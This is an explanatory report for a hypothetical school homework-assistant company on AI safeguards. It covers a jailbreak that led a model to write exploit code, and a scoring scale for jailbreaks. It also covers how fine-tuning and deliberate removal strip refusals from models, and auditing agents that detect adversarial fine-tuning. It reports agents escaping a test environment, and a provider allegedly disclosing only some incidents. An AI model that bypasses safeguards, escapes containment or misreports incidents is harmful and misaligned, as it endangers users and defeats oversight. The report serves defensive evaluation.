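The provider's speed therefore matters as much as the strength of its safeguards. Fixing a bypass after ten people have used it, instead of 1,000, raises the average cost a hundredfold, as would making the bypass a hundred times harder to find. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks that separately scores how easy a bypass is to discover and how easy it is to deploy.

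Fixes can be slow. Landymore's *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models* describes a Ben-Gurion University study in which known bypasses still worked on leading chatbots months after their discovery. One bypass may also work on several providers' models. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Mindgard got sexual and violent images from Grok with a simple prompt that had already worked on ChatGPT. If the homework company switched to its fallback model after such a discovery, the same prompt might still work for pupils. The company can avoid the risk of such images by not offering image generation, which a homework assistant hardly needs.

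Pupils also have more time between them than a professional tester does. If 200 pupils in a year group each spend ten minutes trying to make the assistant say something shocking, they spend about 33 hours in total. They aren't experts, and they will spend most of those hours on the same few ideas. But the Institute's ten-minute result came from a weakness that was already public, and pupils can find such weaknesses online. A pupil who succeeds can send the text that worked to the whole year within hours.

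The homework company may notice this before the provider does. Copied bypasses tend to arrive as nearly identical messages from many accounts, and the provider may not be able to tell pupils apart if it sees only the company's combined traffic. The company can then block the text in its own filter without waiting for the provider to fix the model.

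## How a provider responds to a discovered bypass: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

When someone finds a way around a safeguard, the provider has to decide how fast to fix it, what to tell customers, and how much legitimate use to block in the process. Anthropic had to make these decisions under unusual pressure in June 2026, when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its release and Anthropic withdrew the model from all its customers.

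### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that was available to a few security partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had already attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak.

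Researchers at Amazon found a narrower bypass. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government then learned of their report.

Anthropic received an order from the Department of Commerce at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, describes the letter from commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, under which Anthropic would need a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. US export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered foreign residents of the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way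 to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that day and kept its other models running.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected companies, calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Members of Congress soon had questions about it. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June from Rep. Liccardo's office, identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the order's legal basis and raises its implications for the wider AI industry.

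On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, after 19 days. The newsletter article *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry waited a little longer. The homework company would have had the same delay if it had built on Fable 5 through one of those platforms.

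### What Anthropic, the government and the press said

Anthropic disputed the order on the day it arrived. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a bypass, and that the bypass amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It argued that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that recalling models over findings like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

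By 30 June Anthropic had test results to support this. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work.

Anthropic's two accounts differ on one point. On 12 June it mentioned only the discovery of minor vulnerabilities, and it first mentioned the exploit code on 30 June. In July, it published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, which included exploit development. The classifiers therefore seem to have missed something they were supposed to catch, even if the code would have been little use to a real attacker.

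The government has said much less. Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions. When he withdrew them, he referred to his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion is the export-control term for technology reaching people who aren't allowed to have it. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick also wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. None of these statements explains how dangerous officials thought the bypass was.

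Press accounts vary in how serious they make the finding sound. Fortune attributed the order to fears that people could get around the guardrails. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes what the Amazon researchers obtained as information about how to conduct a cyberattack, which goes further than Anthropic's account. The article discloses that Andrew Ng, whose company publishes the newsletter it appeared in, sits on Amazon's board.

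Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the finding look minor, but its comparison names the models, so others can challenge it. The comparison covers only the bypass Amazon found, and officials may have worried about what a more persistent attacker would find. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, so a gap in those safeguards could matter more than the same gap in a weaker model. The case for suspending Fable 5 depends on whether a narrow bypass makes a wide one more likely, and neither side offered evidence about that in its public statements.

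### What changed in the service

Fable 5 came back with an additional classifier that Anthropic had trained while working with the government. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

That figure covers a single technique, and Anthropic published no equivalent for variations on it. The chance of a bypass also depends on how often someone tries. If each attempt had a 1% chance of getting through, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Account monitoring still matters because it can catch someone who keeps trying. Anthropic gives this as its reason for storing Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days.

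Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, tried both the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have said so itself. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) credits CAISI with confirming the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't attribute the figure to CAISI. CAISI's silence may have nothing to do with Fable 5. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, administration officials had reportedly told CAISI before the suspension to stop publishing its evaluations. A builder should treat both the figure and the endorsement as Anthropic's claims rather than as independent confirmation.

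The new classifier also blocks more legitimate requests, particularly in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic warned customers about this but didn't say how many more. Some users complained that the model now refused basic biology questions. Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms but gave no date. The next version, Fable 5.1, came out in September, and Anthropic said it would allow some vulnerability discovery while still blocking the riskier requests that Fable 5 blocked.

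These false alarms could affect the homework company even though its product has nothing to do with cyberattacks. Anthropic intends the classifiers to allow secure coding, debugging and the security practices that schools teach, but its deliberate safety margin also catches harmless requests. The classifiers might block a pupil's question about why her login program accepts any password, or another pupil's question about how a virus enters a cell.

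What happens to a blocked request depends on how the company reaches the model. In its announcement, Anthropic said it would notify users of a block and send the request to Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about Fable 5's first days on the market, explains that this rerouting was automatic in Anthropic's own apps, while blocked API requests failed unless the customer had enabled a fallback.

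With a fallback enabled, Opus 4.8 would answer some pupils, so the company needs to know how often this happens. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's figure at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. At that rate, a company with 10,000 tutoring sessions a week would have fewer than 500 in which Opus 4.8 gave at least one answer. However, the figure covers all of Anthropic's customers and predates the stricter classifier, so the company would have to count its own fallbacks.

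Rerouting can also distort test results. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded each switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to see which model had replied. A builder who measured the refusal rate without checking this could count Opus 4.8's refusals as Fable 5's.

### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide whether Amazon's finding justified a suspension. While the models were still restricted, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommended that the government set up a standing process to collect reports of jailbreaks, assess how severe they are and match its response to that. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria:

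1. Capability gain is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available, including other AI models.
2. Breadth is how many different tasks or targets the same technique works on.
3. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill somebody who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

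In the July draft, the four scores add up to a severity level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the result if they think it is too low, for example when no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, "Informational".

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would probably score zero, because weaker models could do the same things. That doesn't settle the dispute, since Anthropic wrote the draft after the suspension and chose the comparison models, which heavily affect the score. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe software flaw disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone knew about it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects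 Log4Shell.

In November the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, whose four factors closely match those in Anthropic's proposal. Tom's Hardware calls the two documents "strikingly similar" and notes that Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but could not confirm that one came from the other. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that the Forum will test the framework on different jailbreaks and invited comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advised against relying on the framework in the meantime. In late November, Anthropic still described its own version as an early draft.

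Both scales are for cyberattacks, but the homework company can apply the Forum's scale to a bypass of its assistant. Suppose a pupil finds text that makes the assistant answer questions about self-harm methods, which it normally declines. The text works on many such questions but not on drugs or sexual content, and by lunchtime someone has posted it in the year group's chat. The scores of 0 and 3 below follow the Forum's definitions as Tom's Hardware describes them, and the pupil's bypass gets an approximate score on each criterion.

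| Criterion | Scores 0 if | Scores 3 if | The pupil's bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools do as well | The model performs about as well as one without safeguards | 0, if a web search finds the same information |
| Breadth | It works for one specific action or target | It works across at least two unrelated categories | 1, many questions but a single subject |
| Ease of weaponisation | Experts have to steer the model | A novice can use it with little effort | 3, any pupil can paste the text |
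| Discoverability | Finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up | 3, the year group already has it |

The scores add up to 7 out of 12, but the Forum treats capability gain as a ceiling on the other scores, so the bypass would get the lowest rating. That makes sense for cyberattacks, where a criminal who can get the same help elsewhere gains nothing, but it is a poor guide for a school. A thirteen-year-old in distress may never have searched for the information and may trust an answer from the homework assistant. The Forum cautions that a jailbreak that gets a zero can still be harmful, and that companies should handle it through their ordinary policies.

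The company should therefore compare the answer with what a pupil would normally see on a school device. The capability gain score might then be 2 and the total 9. The company should also record who is likely to receive the answer, which none of the four criteria covers. It should treat any working bypass on self-harm as urgent, regardless of its total.

### Judging the response as a customer

Customers lost Claude in the dispute with the Department of War because Anthropic kept a restriction, and they lost Fable 5 in June because the government doubted that a safeguard was strong enough. The homework company could lose a model for either reason, even if it never asked for looser or tighter rules, so it shouldn't judge a provider's response only by whether the bypass stopped working.

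Anthropic announced the new classifier 18 days after the order. Customers had been able to use the original Fable 5 for only three days, so few people had the chance to copy the bypass before the suspension. If the model had stayed online, 18 days would have been a long time for the bypass to circulate among pupils. The time a provider takes to notice a problem also matters. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog rud.is, describes Anthropic's disclosure of a gap in a classifier for chemical and biological misuse that went unnoticed for eleven months.

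Anthropic now has a team monitoring its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and promises to start work immediately on the most severe ones, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. Its new reward programme for reports covers cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The homework company should ask where to report a self-harm bypass and how soon someone would act on it.

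**Disclosure.** Anthropic told the public about the order on the evening it arrived. It later explained what the Amazon researchers had done, what Anthropic had changed and the drawbacks for users. Its explanation compares well with the government's. Anthropic did not say how often the new classifier blocks harmless requests or who else had checked the 99% figure, and a customer would want to know both.

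After a fix, the company using the model has to work out which blocked requests were legitimate, handle the refusals in its software and test the model that answers instead. It can compare results on the same set of ordinary homework questions before and after the fix to see whether the product has become worse at answering them.

Customers had no notice of the suspension. Greenberg Traurig points out that companies whose software automatically adopts the newest model may be especially exposed, since they could have moved to Fable 5 on Tuesday and lost it on Friday. The firm suggests checking model names, aliases and fallback settings for anything that still leads to a restricted model, and recording when access stopped and what replaced it. Opus 4.8 was available throughout, so the homework company could have switched to it within the same contract.

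Switching providers would not remove this risk. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government also required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July. The Center for AI Safety expects such interventions to become more frequent as models grow more capable. A future order might also affect builders more directly. If a provider kept a restricted model running and left its customers to exclude foreign nationals, the homework company would have to check every pupil's nationality or stop using the model.

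## Losing safeguards through fine-tuning and open weights

A builder can also lose safeguards by fine-tuning a model. Suppose the homework company fine-tunes a model on marked exam papers so that it grades answers as a teacher would. The papers contain nothing harmful, but the fine-tuned model may refuse fewer requests for self-harm methods than the original.

### Why harmless training data weakens refusals

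Fine-tuning makes a model's answers more like the customer's examples by changing the same parameters that the provider adjusted to teach it to refuse. Exam papers contain no refusals, so fine-tuning on them does nothing to preserve the model's earlier refusal training and may overwrite it.

Researchers measure the damage by the attack success rate, which is close to zero for a model fresh from safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that the rate typically rises sharply after training on harmless data, and in some earlier studies it levelled off after as few as 100 examples. A company with a few hundred exam papers therefore can't assume that its fine-tuning job is too small to matter. The paper argues that harmless training disrupts a mechanism on the output side of the model that steers harmful requests towards a refusal, and that this also explains why the refusals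 can be recovered.

The experiment closest to the homework company's plans comes from *RefusalGuard* (2026), which trained two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on a collection of school maths problems. Both became substantially less safe, although the drop was smaller than after training on harmful data. The paper's own training method, which protects the parts of the model involved in refusing, kept the models much safer and still gave competitive maths results. A model can therefore get better at maths without losing its refusals, but whoever runs the training has to apply such a method, and if the homework company fine-tunes a closed model, that is the provider.

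Both models date from 2024, and a large closed model might hold up better or worse. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that found the choice of harmless examples affects how much safety a model loses, so a good result with another company's exam papers is weak evidence of how a model would hold up after training on this company's. The company would have to re-test after every training job. Alternatively, it could leave the model's parameters unchanged and include the mark scheme in the instructions for each request, but each request would then cost more.

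### Which safeguards remain in each arrangement

Classifiers and account monitoring run separately from the model, so changing the model's parameters doesn't change them. If a fine-tuned model starts to answer questions about overdoses, a classifier that reads the answers can still block them. Ansari cautions that such controls depend on the cooperation of the company deploying the model and are less effective when people run open-weight models themselves.

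A classifier that still works after fine-tuning doesn't fully make up for lost refusals. Suppose pupils send 1,000 prohibited requests, the model refuses 95% of them, and the classifier blocks 90% of the answers that remain. Five harmful answers get through. If fine-tuning cuts the model's refusals to 50% and the classifier still blocks 90%, 50 get through.

| | Closed model as supplied | Closed model fine-tuned through the provider's service | Open-weight model run by the builder or a host |
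|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | As the provider released them | Possibly weaker | As released, until somebody modifies the copy |
| Classifiers | Provider's or platform's, if they cover the model | The same, if they also cover fine-tuned models | The host's, if it runs any |
| Account monitoring | Provider or platform | Provider or platform, which can also check the training job | Host, if there is one |
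| Builder's own filter | Yes, if the builder adds one | Yes, if the builder adds one | Yes, if the builder adds one |
| Who can restore refusals | Provider | Builder, by going back to the original model; provider, by changing how it trains | Builder, by reloading the original file or training again |
| Who can restore classifiers | Provider or platform | Provider or platform | Builder or host |

A builder who fine-tunes a closed model should ask the provider in writing whether every classifier that covers the original also covers the fine-tuned version. AWS said only that its classifiers might cover a fine-tuned model. The builder also cannot return to the original once the provider retires it.

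Builders have the most power to restore lost safeguards when they use an open-weight model, but nobody else will restore them. If an engineer at the homework company replaces the model file with a badly fine-tuned one, no provider will notice, and only the company's own filter and tests can keep the mistake from affecting pupils.

### What open-weight models do once their safeguards are gone

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI measured how much protection open-weight models lose when someone deliberately removes their safeguards. They tested Meta's Llama-3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

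They first counted how often each model complied with 1,111 dangerous requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Then they tested its knowledge of the same fields with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions, harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. Multiplying the two scores gave an estimate of how much dangerous help a user could get:

effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests answered × share of knowledge questions correct

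The Llama-3 models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests as released, and with up to 95% after their safeguards were removed. Their knowledge scores barely changed. Biology accuracy ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, with or without safeguards. Meta's safety training had apparently stopped the models from revealing dangerous information without removing it from them.

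That explains why the gap widens as models get larger. If a model that gets 55% of the knowledge questions right goes from answering 5% of dangerous requests to 95%, its score rises from about 0.03 to 0.52. For a model that gets 85% right, the same change raises the score from about 0.04 to 0.81. The two models look almost equally safe until somebody removes the safeguards, so a builder can learn little about the modified version by testing the released one.

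Removing safeguards by fine-tuning also made the models worse at harmless trivia questions, usually by 10 to 30 percentage points. Another removal technique left the quality of their answers almost unchanged, so a builder can't rely on poor answers to detect a tampered copy.

Dombrowski and colleagues call their estimate a proxy. It would overstate the danger if models were less accurate on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones in the test. They studied only two families of models, whose safeguards were not built to resist tampering, though earlier attempts at tamper-resistant safeguards had proved fairly brittle. Both families are well behind the open-weight models of late 2026, such as GLM 5.3. If the trend with size carries over to newer and more knowledgeable models, removing their safeguards would expose more dangerous knowledge, but this needs to be measured. In 2025, the researchers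 found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek tested their models with the safeguards removed.

These results matter more to society than to a school. If a stranger strips the safeguards from a copy of Llama, the homework company's copy stays the same, and pupils can send it messages but can't change its parameters. The company's risk is downloading a copy whose safeguards have already been removed or weakened. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that a well-meaning developer may weaken a model's safeguards by accident and then publish the result. The company should therefore download the model from the organisation that trained it and check that the file matches the published original.

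### Detecting harmful fine-tuning jobs

A provider that sells fine-tuning can inspect a customer's training data and test the finished model before anyone uses it. Filters that check examples one at a time can miss a harmful fine-tuning job, because each example may look harmless.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had an AI agent investigate whole fine-tuning jobs. The agent could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run tests on it. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers used OpenAI's service to create 13 fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, eight from known attacks and five from harmless projects. The agent audited each version 20 times.

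| What the auditor used | Harmful jobs caught | Harmless jobs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A standard test with harmful requests | 19.4% | 1% |
| The training data only | 23.1% | 1% |
| All tools | 56.2% | 1% |
| All tools, with no false alarms allowed | 6.2% | 0% |
| Training data and questions to both models, with ten audits combined by another agent | 49.4% | 0% |

The standard test did badly because some of the altered models misbehaved only when a user approached them in a particular way. The false-alarm rates are rough because they come from only 100 audits, 20 on each of five harmless models, so 1% is a single audit.

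Even a low false-alarm rate would matter at a provider's scale. If 100 of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs were harmful, an auditor that performed as in the table's third row would catch 56, miss 44, and flag 99 harmless jobs. Most of the flagged customers would be honest, like the homework company, and the provider would have to choose between delaying them and checking less strictly. Egler and colleagues concluded that the method needed more work before providers could use it in production. The fine-tuned models and the auditor are all older than the leading models of late 2026, and improved auditors will also have to detect improved attacks.

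Some of the false alarms were partly justified. A model trained on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very coherently. The researchers classed the job as harmless because nobody intended harm, but the homework company would want to know if its own fine-tuning job had the same effect. With more tools, the auditor could detect this kind of subtle, accidental weakening. A provider that looks only for deliberate attacks might still approve such a job, so its approval doesn't prove that the model still refuses harmful requests.

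### The case for running an open-weight model

A downloaded model doesn't change by itself, and no provider can force the homework company onto a new version, so the company can keep the version it tested for as long as it likes. The test results stay valid while the company's software and settings stay the same.

The company can also inspect an open-weight model more closely. It can run thousands of prohibited test requests on its own computers without a provider mistaking them for misuse and suspending its account. Outside specialists can examine the model's parameters, as researchers have done to study how fine-tuning damages refusals.

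A downloaded model would have kept working when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, and a provider's policy change could not have altered it. Dombrowski and colleagues also list privacy as a benefit, since a company that runs the model itself doesn't have to send its users' data elsewhere. In a school product, a pupil's message about self-harm wouldn't have to reach a reviewer at a cloud platform.

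In return, the company would have to take over the provider's work. If pupils find a bypass, it will keep working until the company blocks it, because the model itself doesn't change. The company would need its own self-harm filter, someone to watch for misuse and a way to learn about new bypasses. It could pay a host for some of this, but the host can also change its filters or retire the model. The company could then move the same file to another host and keep the trained refusals, but it would lose the first host's filters.

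Downloadable models also come with conditions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) list licence terms that stop a model from counting as free and open-source under EU law, such as a ban on commercial use or a separate licence above a certain number of users. Companies that release models that do count as open-source, and don't charge for them, do not have to give builders documentation unless the model is among the most powerful. A builder may therefore know less about how such a model was made, despite having the whole model.

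The homework company's choice depends mostly on whether it can build a good self-harm filter and keep it up to date. If it can't, it would do better with a closed model as supplied, provided that the model's refusals on self-harm are strong, because the provider would maintain those refusals.

### When a builder takes on a provider's duties in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can take on these duties if it modifies the model. If it uses the model as supplied, it has none of them, although other rules may apply to its product.

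According to the European Commission, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. A builder that can't find out or estimate the original figure can use a fixed one, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations of a training run:

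- about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk
- about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it doesn't

The homework company would use far less than a third of the original model's training computation. Computation grows roughly in proportion to the size of the model and the amount of training data, so to reach the threshold, a builder would have to fine-tune a model on about a third as much data as its original maker used. If the maker trained on 10 trillion words and the company trained once on 10 million words of exam papers, the company would use about a millionth of the original computation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold.

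A builder above the threshold must document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the builder takes on all the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission within two weeks. When a builder fine-tunes a model through a provider's service, the Commission decides case by case whether the builder or the original provider made the modification. Control of the parameters may be an important factor, and providers of closed models normally keep that control.

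The computation threshold is a poor guide to whether a model's safeguards survived, because fine-tuning on 100 examples takes negligible computation and can remove most of the model's refusals. The Commission's broader test also covers changes in systemic risk, so it could in principle apply to a small modification that strips the safeguards from a powerful model. But the FAQ ties the change of status specifically to the one-third threshold. A builder below that threshold has no new duties as a model provider, even though its model may no longer be safe.

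The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office expects to start with technical discussions with companies and use its formal powers if those fail.

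Changing a product can have legal consequences even if the model inside it stays the same. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that a company that modifies a high-risk AI system may become that system's provider. The rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, but the Act treats some educational uses as high-risk, and an assistant that marks pupils' work may be one of them. The homework company should therefore take legal advice before it adds marking.

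## Whether a provider's willingness to defend its safeguards can be verified

A builder that uses a closed model as supplied depends on the provider to maintain its refusals and classifiers, even under pressure from a customer, a rival or a government. A "firm" provider keeps a safeguard when doing so loses it money or customers, while a "yielding" provider gives it up. The two usually look the same because providers are rarely under such pressure, so the builder can learn very little from a quiet year. It needs evidence that a firm provider would produce and a yielding one probably wouldn't.

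### How far a piece of evidence should move a builder

Suppose the company starts with no opinion and gives its provider a 50% chance of being firm. The provider then declares in public that it will never weaken its protections for children. Perhaps 95% of firm providers would declare this, but 85% of yielding ones would too, since it costs them almost nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the new confidence:

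confidence = (p × f) ÷ (p × f + (1 − p) × y)

In this formula, p is the starting confidence, f is the share of firm providers that would produce the evidence, and y is the share of yielding providers that would. For the public statement, the result is 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.425), or about 53%. Turning away a large customer that wanted the protections removed is stronger evidence. If 60% of firm providers would do that and only 10% of yielding ones would, confidence rises from 50% to about 86%.

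All these percentages are illustrative. Nobody has counted how often providers defend their safeguards under pressure, and there are too few large providers for a count to mean much.

With the same numbers, the company's estimate would fall to 25% if the provider declined to make the statement, and to 31% if it gave in to the large customer. The main reason to ask for the statement is therefore to see whether the provider hesitates. But if a provider has never faced a demand like the large customer's, its clean record should not change the estimate.

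| Kind of evidence | What makes it hard for a yielding provider to produce | Firm providers that would produce it | Yielding providers that would | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Almost nothing | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| Published safety framework | Some work, and outsiders can compare versions | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| Legal duty with no known breach | A fine, if somebody notices the breach | 90% | 60% | 60% |
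| Good report from an outside evaluator who is free to publish | The evaluator may find the weakness | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| Refusal that costs the provider something | The lost money or customers | 60% | 10% | 86% |

Readers can substitute their own numbers. If 30% of yielding providers would also refuse the large customer, because refusing would please everyone else, confidence reaches only 67%. A refusal is strong evidence only if the provider stood to lose something real and knew it beforehand.

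Legal duties may reveal little about a provider's character, but they add consequences for giving in to pressure, so a provider that would otherwise yield may hold firm for as long as the law is in force. An outside test mostly shows whether the safeguards work today. The homework company needs to know that too, but a provider can have excellent classifiers and still switch them off next year.

### What providers write about themselves

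In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

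If those figures are right, a builder who relied on OpenAI's announcements knew of at most a third of the incidents. The figures are still allegations, and the two counts may define an incident differently. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replies that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the state appears to be singling it out for a problem every major lab has found.

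Safety frameworks should be better evidence than announcements, because in them a company writes down in advance what it will do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, examined how much the frameworks of twelve companies commit them to. They scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, from 0% if it never mentions the subject to 100%. A promise that "we will" do something scored higher than a statement that "we may consider" it. Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

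The overall score is the average of the scores for four groups of criteria: how a company identifies risks, whether it measures them against a stated limit, how it reduces them, and who inside the company can object.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Reducing risks | Measuring risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
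| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

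Some of this is because the field is new, whereas nuclear power has had decades to develop its rules. But a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, so most companies could promise much more just by adopting commitments that others have already made.

The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is too small to guide a purchase. If risk identification counted double, OpenAI would lead 33.0% to 32.6%.

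The detailed findings are more useful than the ranking. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, so an outsider can't tell when a company has accepted too much. Most kept significant steps optional, including a pause in development, and didn't make clear who could veto a decision. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic committed to outside reviews about once a year, but only of whether it followed its own procedures.

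Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks, which can differ from what the companies do. They note that xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, yet xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies normally report them. A company with good practices and a thin document would score too low. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

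Such a rating can quickly lose its value. The highest-scoring framework in the study was version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026, after nine months in force, with a version that no longer has the same commitment to pause.

SaferAI scored Meta one point higher than Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also rates Google DeepMind above Meta. AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index count research and other conduct as well as a company's safety framework, which largely explains the disagreement. SaferAI's criteria concern catastrophic risks, so none of its scores covers the filter that protects a thirteen-year-old. The homework company can still use the criteria to choose questions for its provider, such as who can veto a change to a safeguard.

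### What the law makes checkable

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that also covers models they use only internally. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Anyone can read these documents, but only the attorney general can seek fines. Stelling and colleagues note that the fines run up to $1 million per violation, and that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

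Fining a company for breaking its own promises also gives it a reason to promise less. It might write "we may pause" instead of "we will pause", because a "may" is hard to break. If a "will" becomes a "may" between two versions of a framework, the company's lawyers may have asked for the change even if its practice stayed the same.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also covers large developers, who will have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. A builder that wants to rely on Illinois's SB 315 should check the final text for its starting date, the companies it covers and whether it requires an outside audit. On outside review, SB 53 only requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators.

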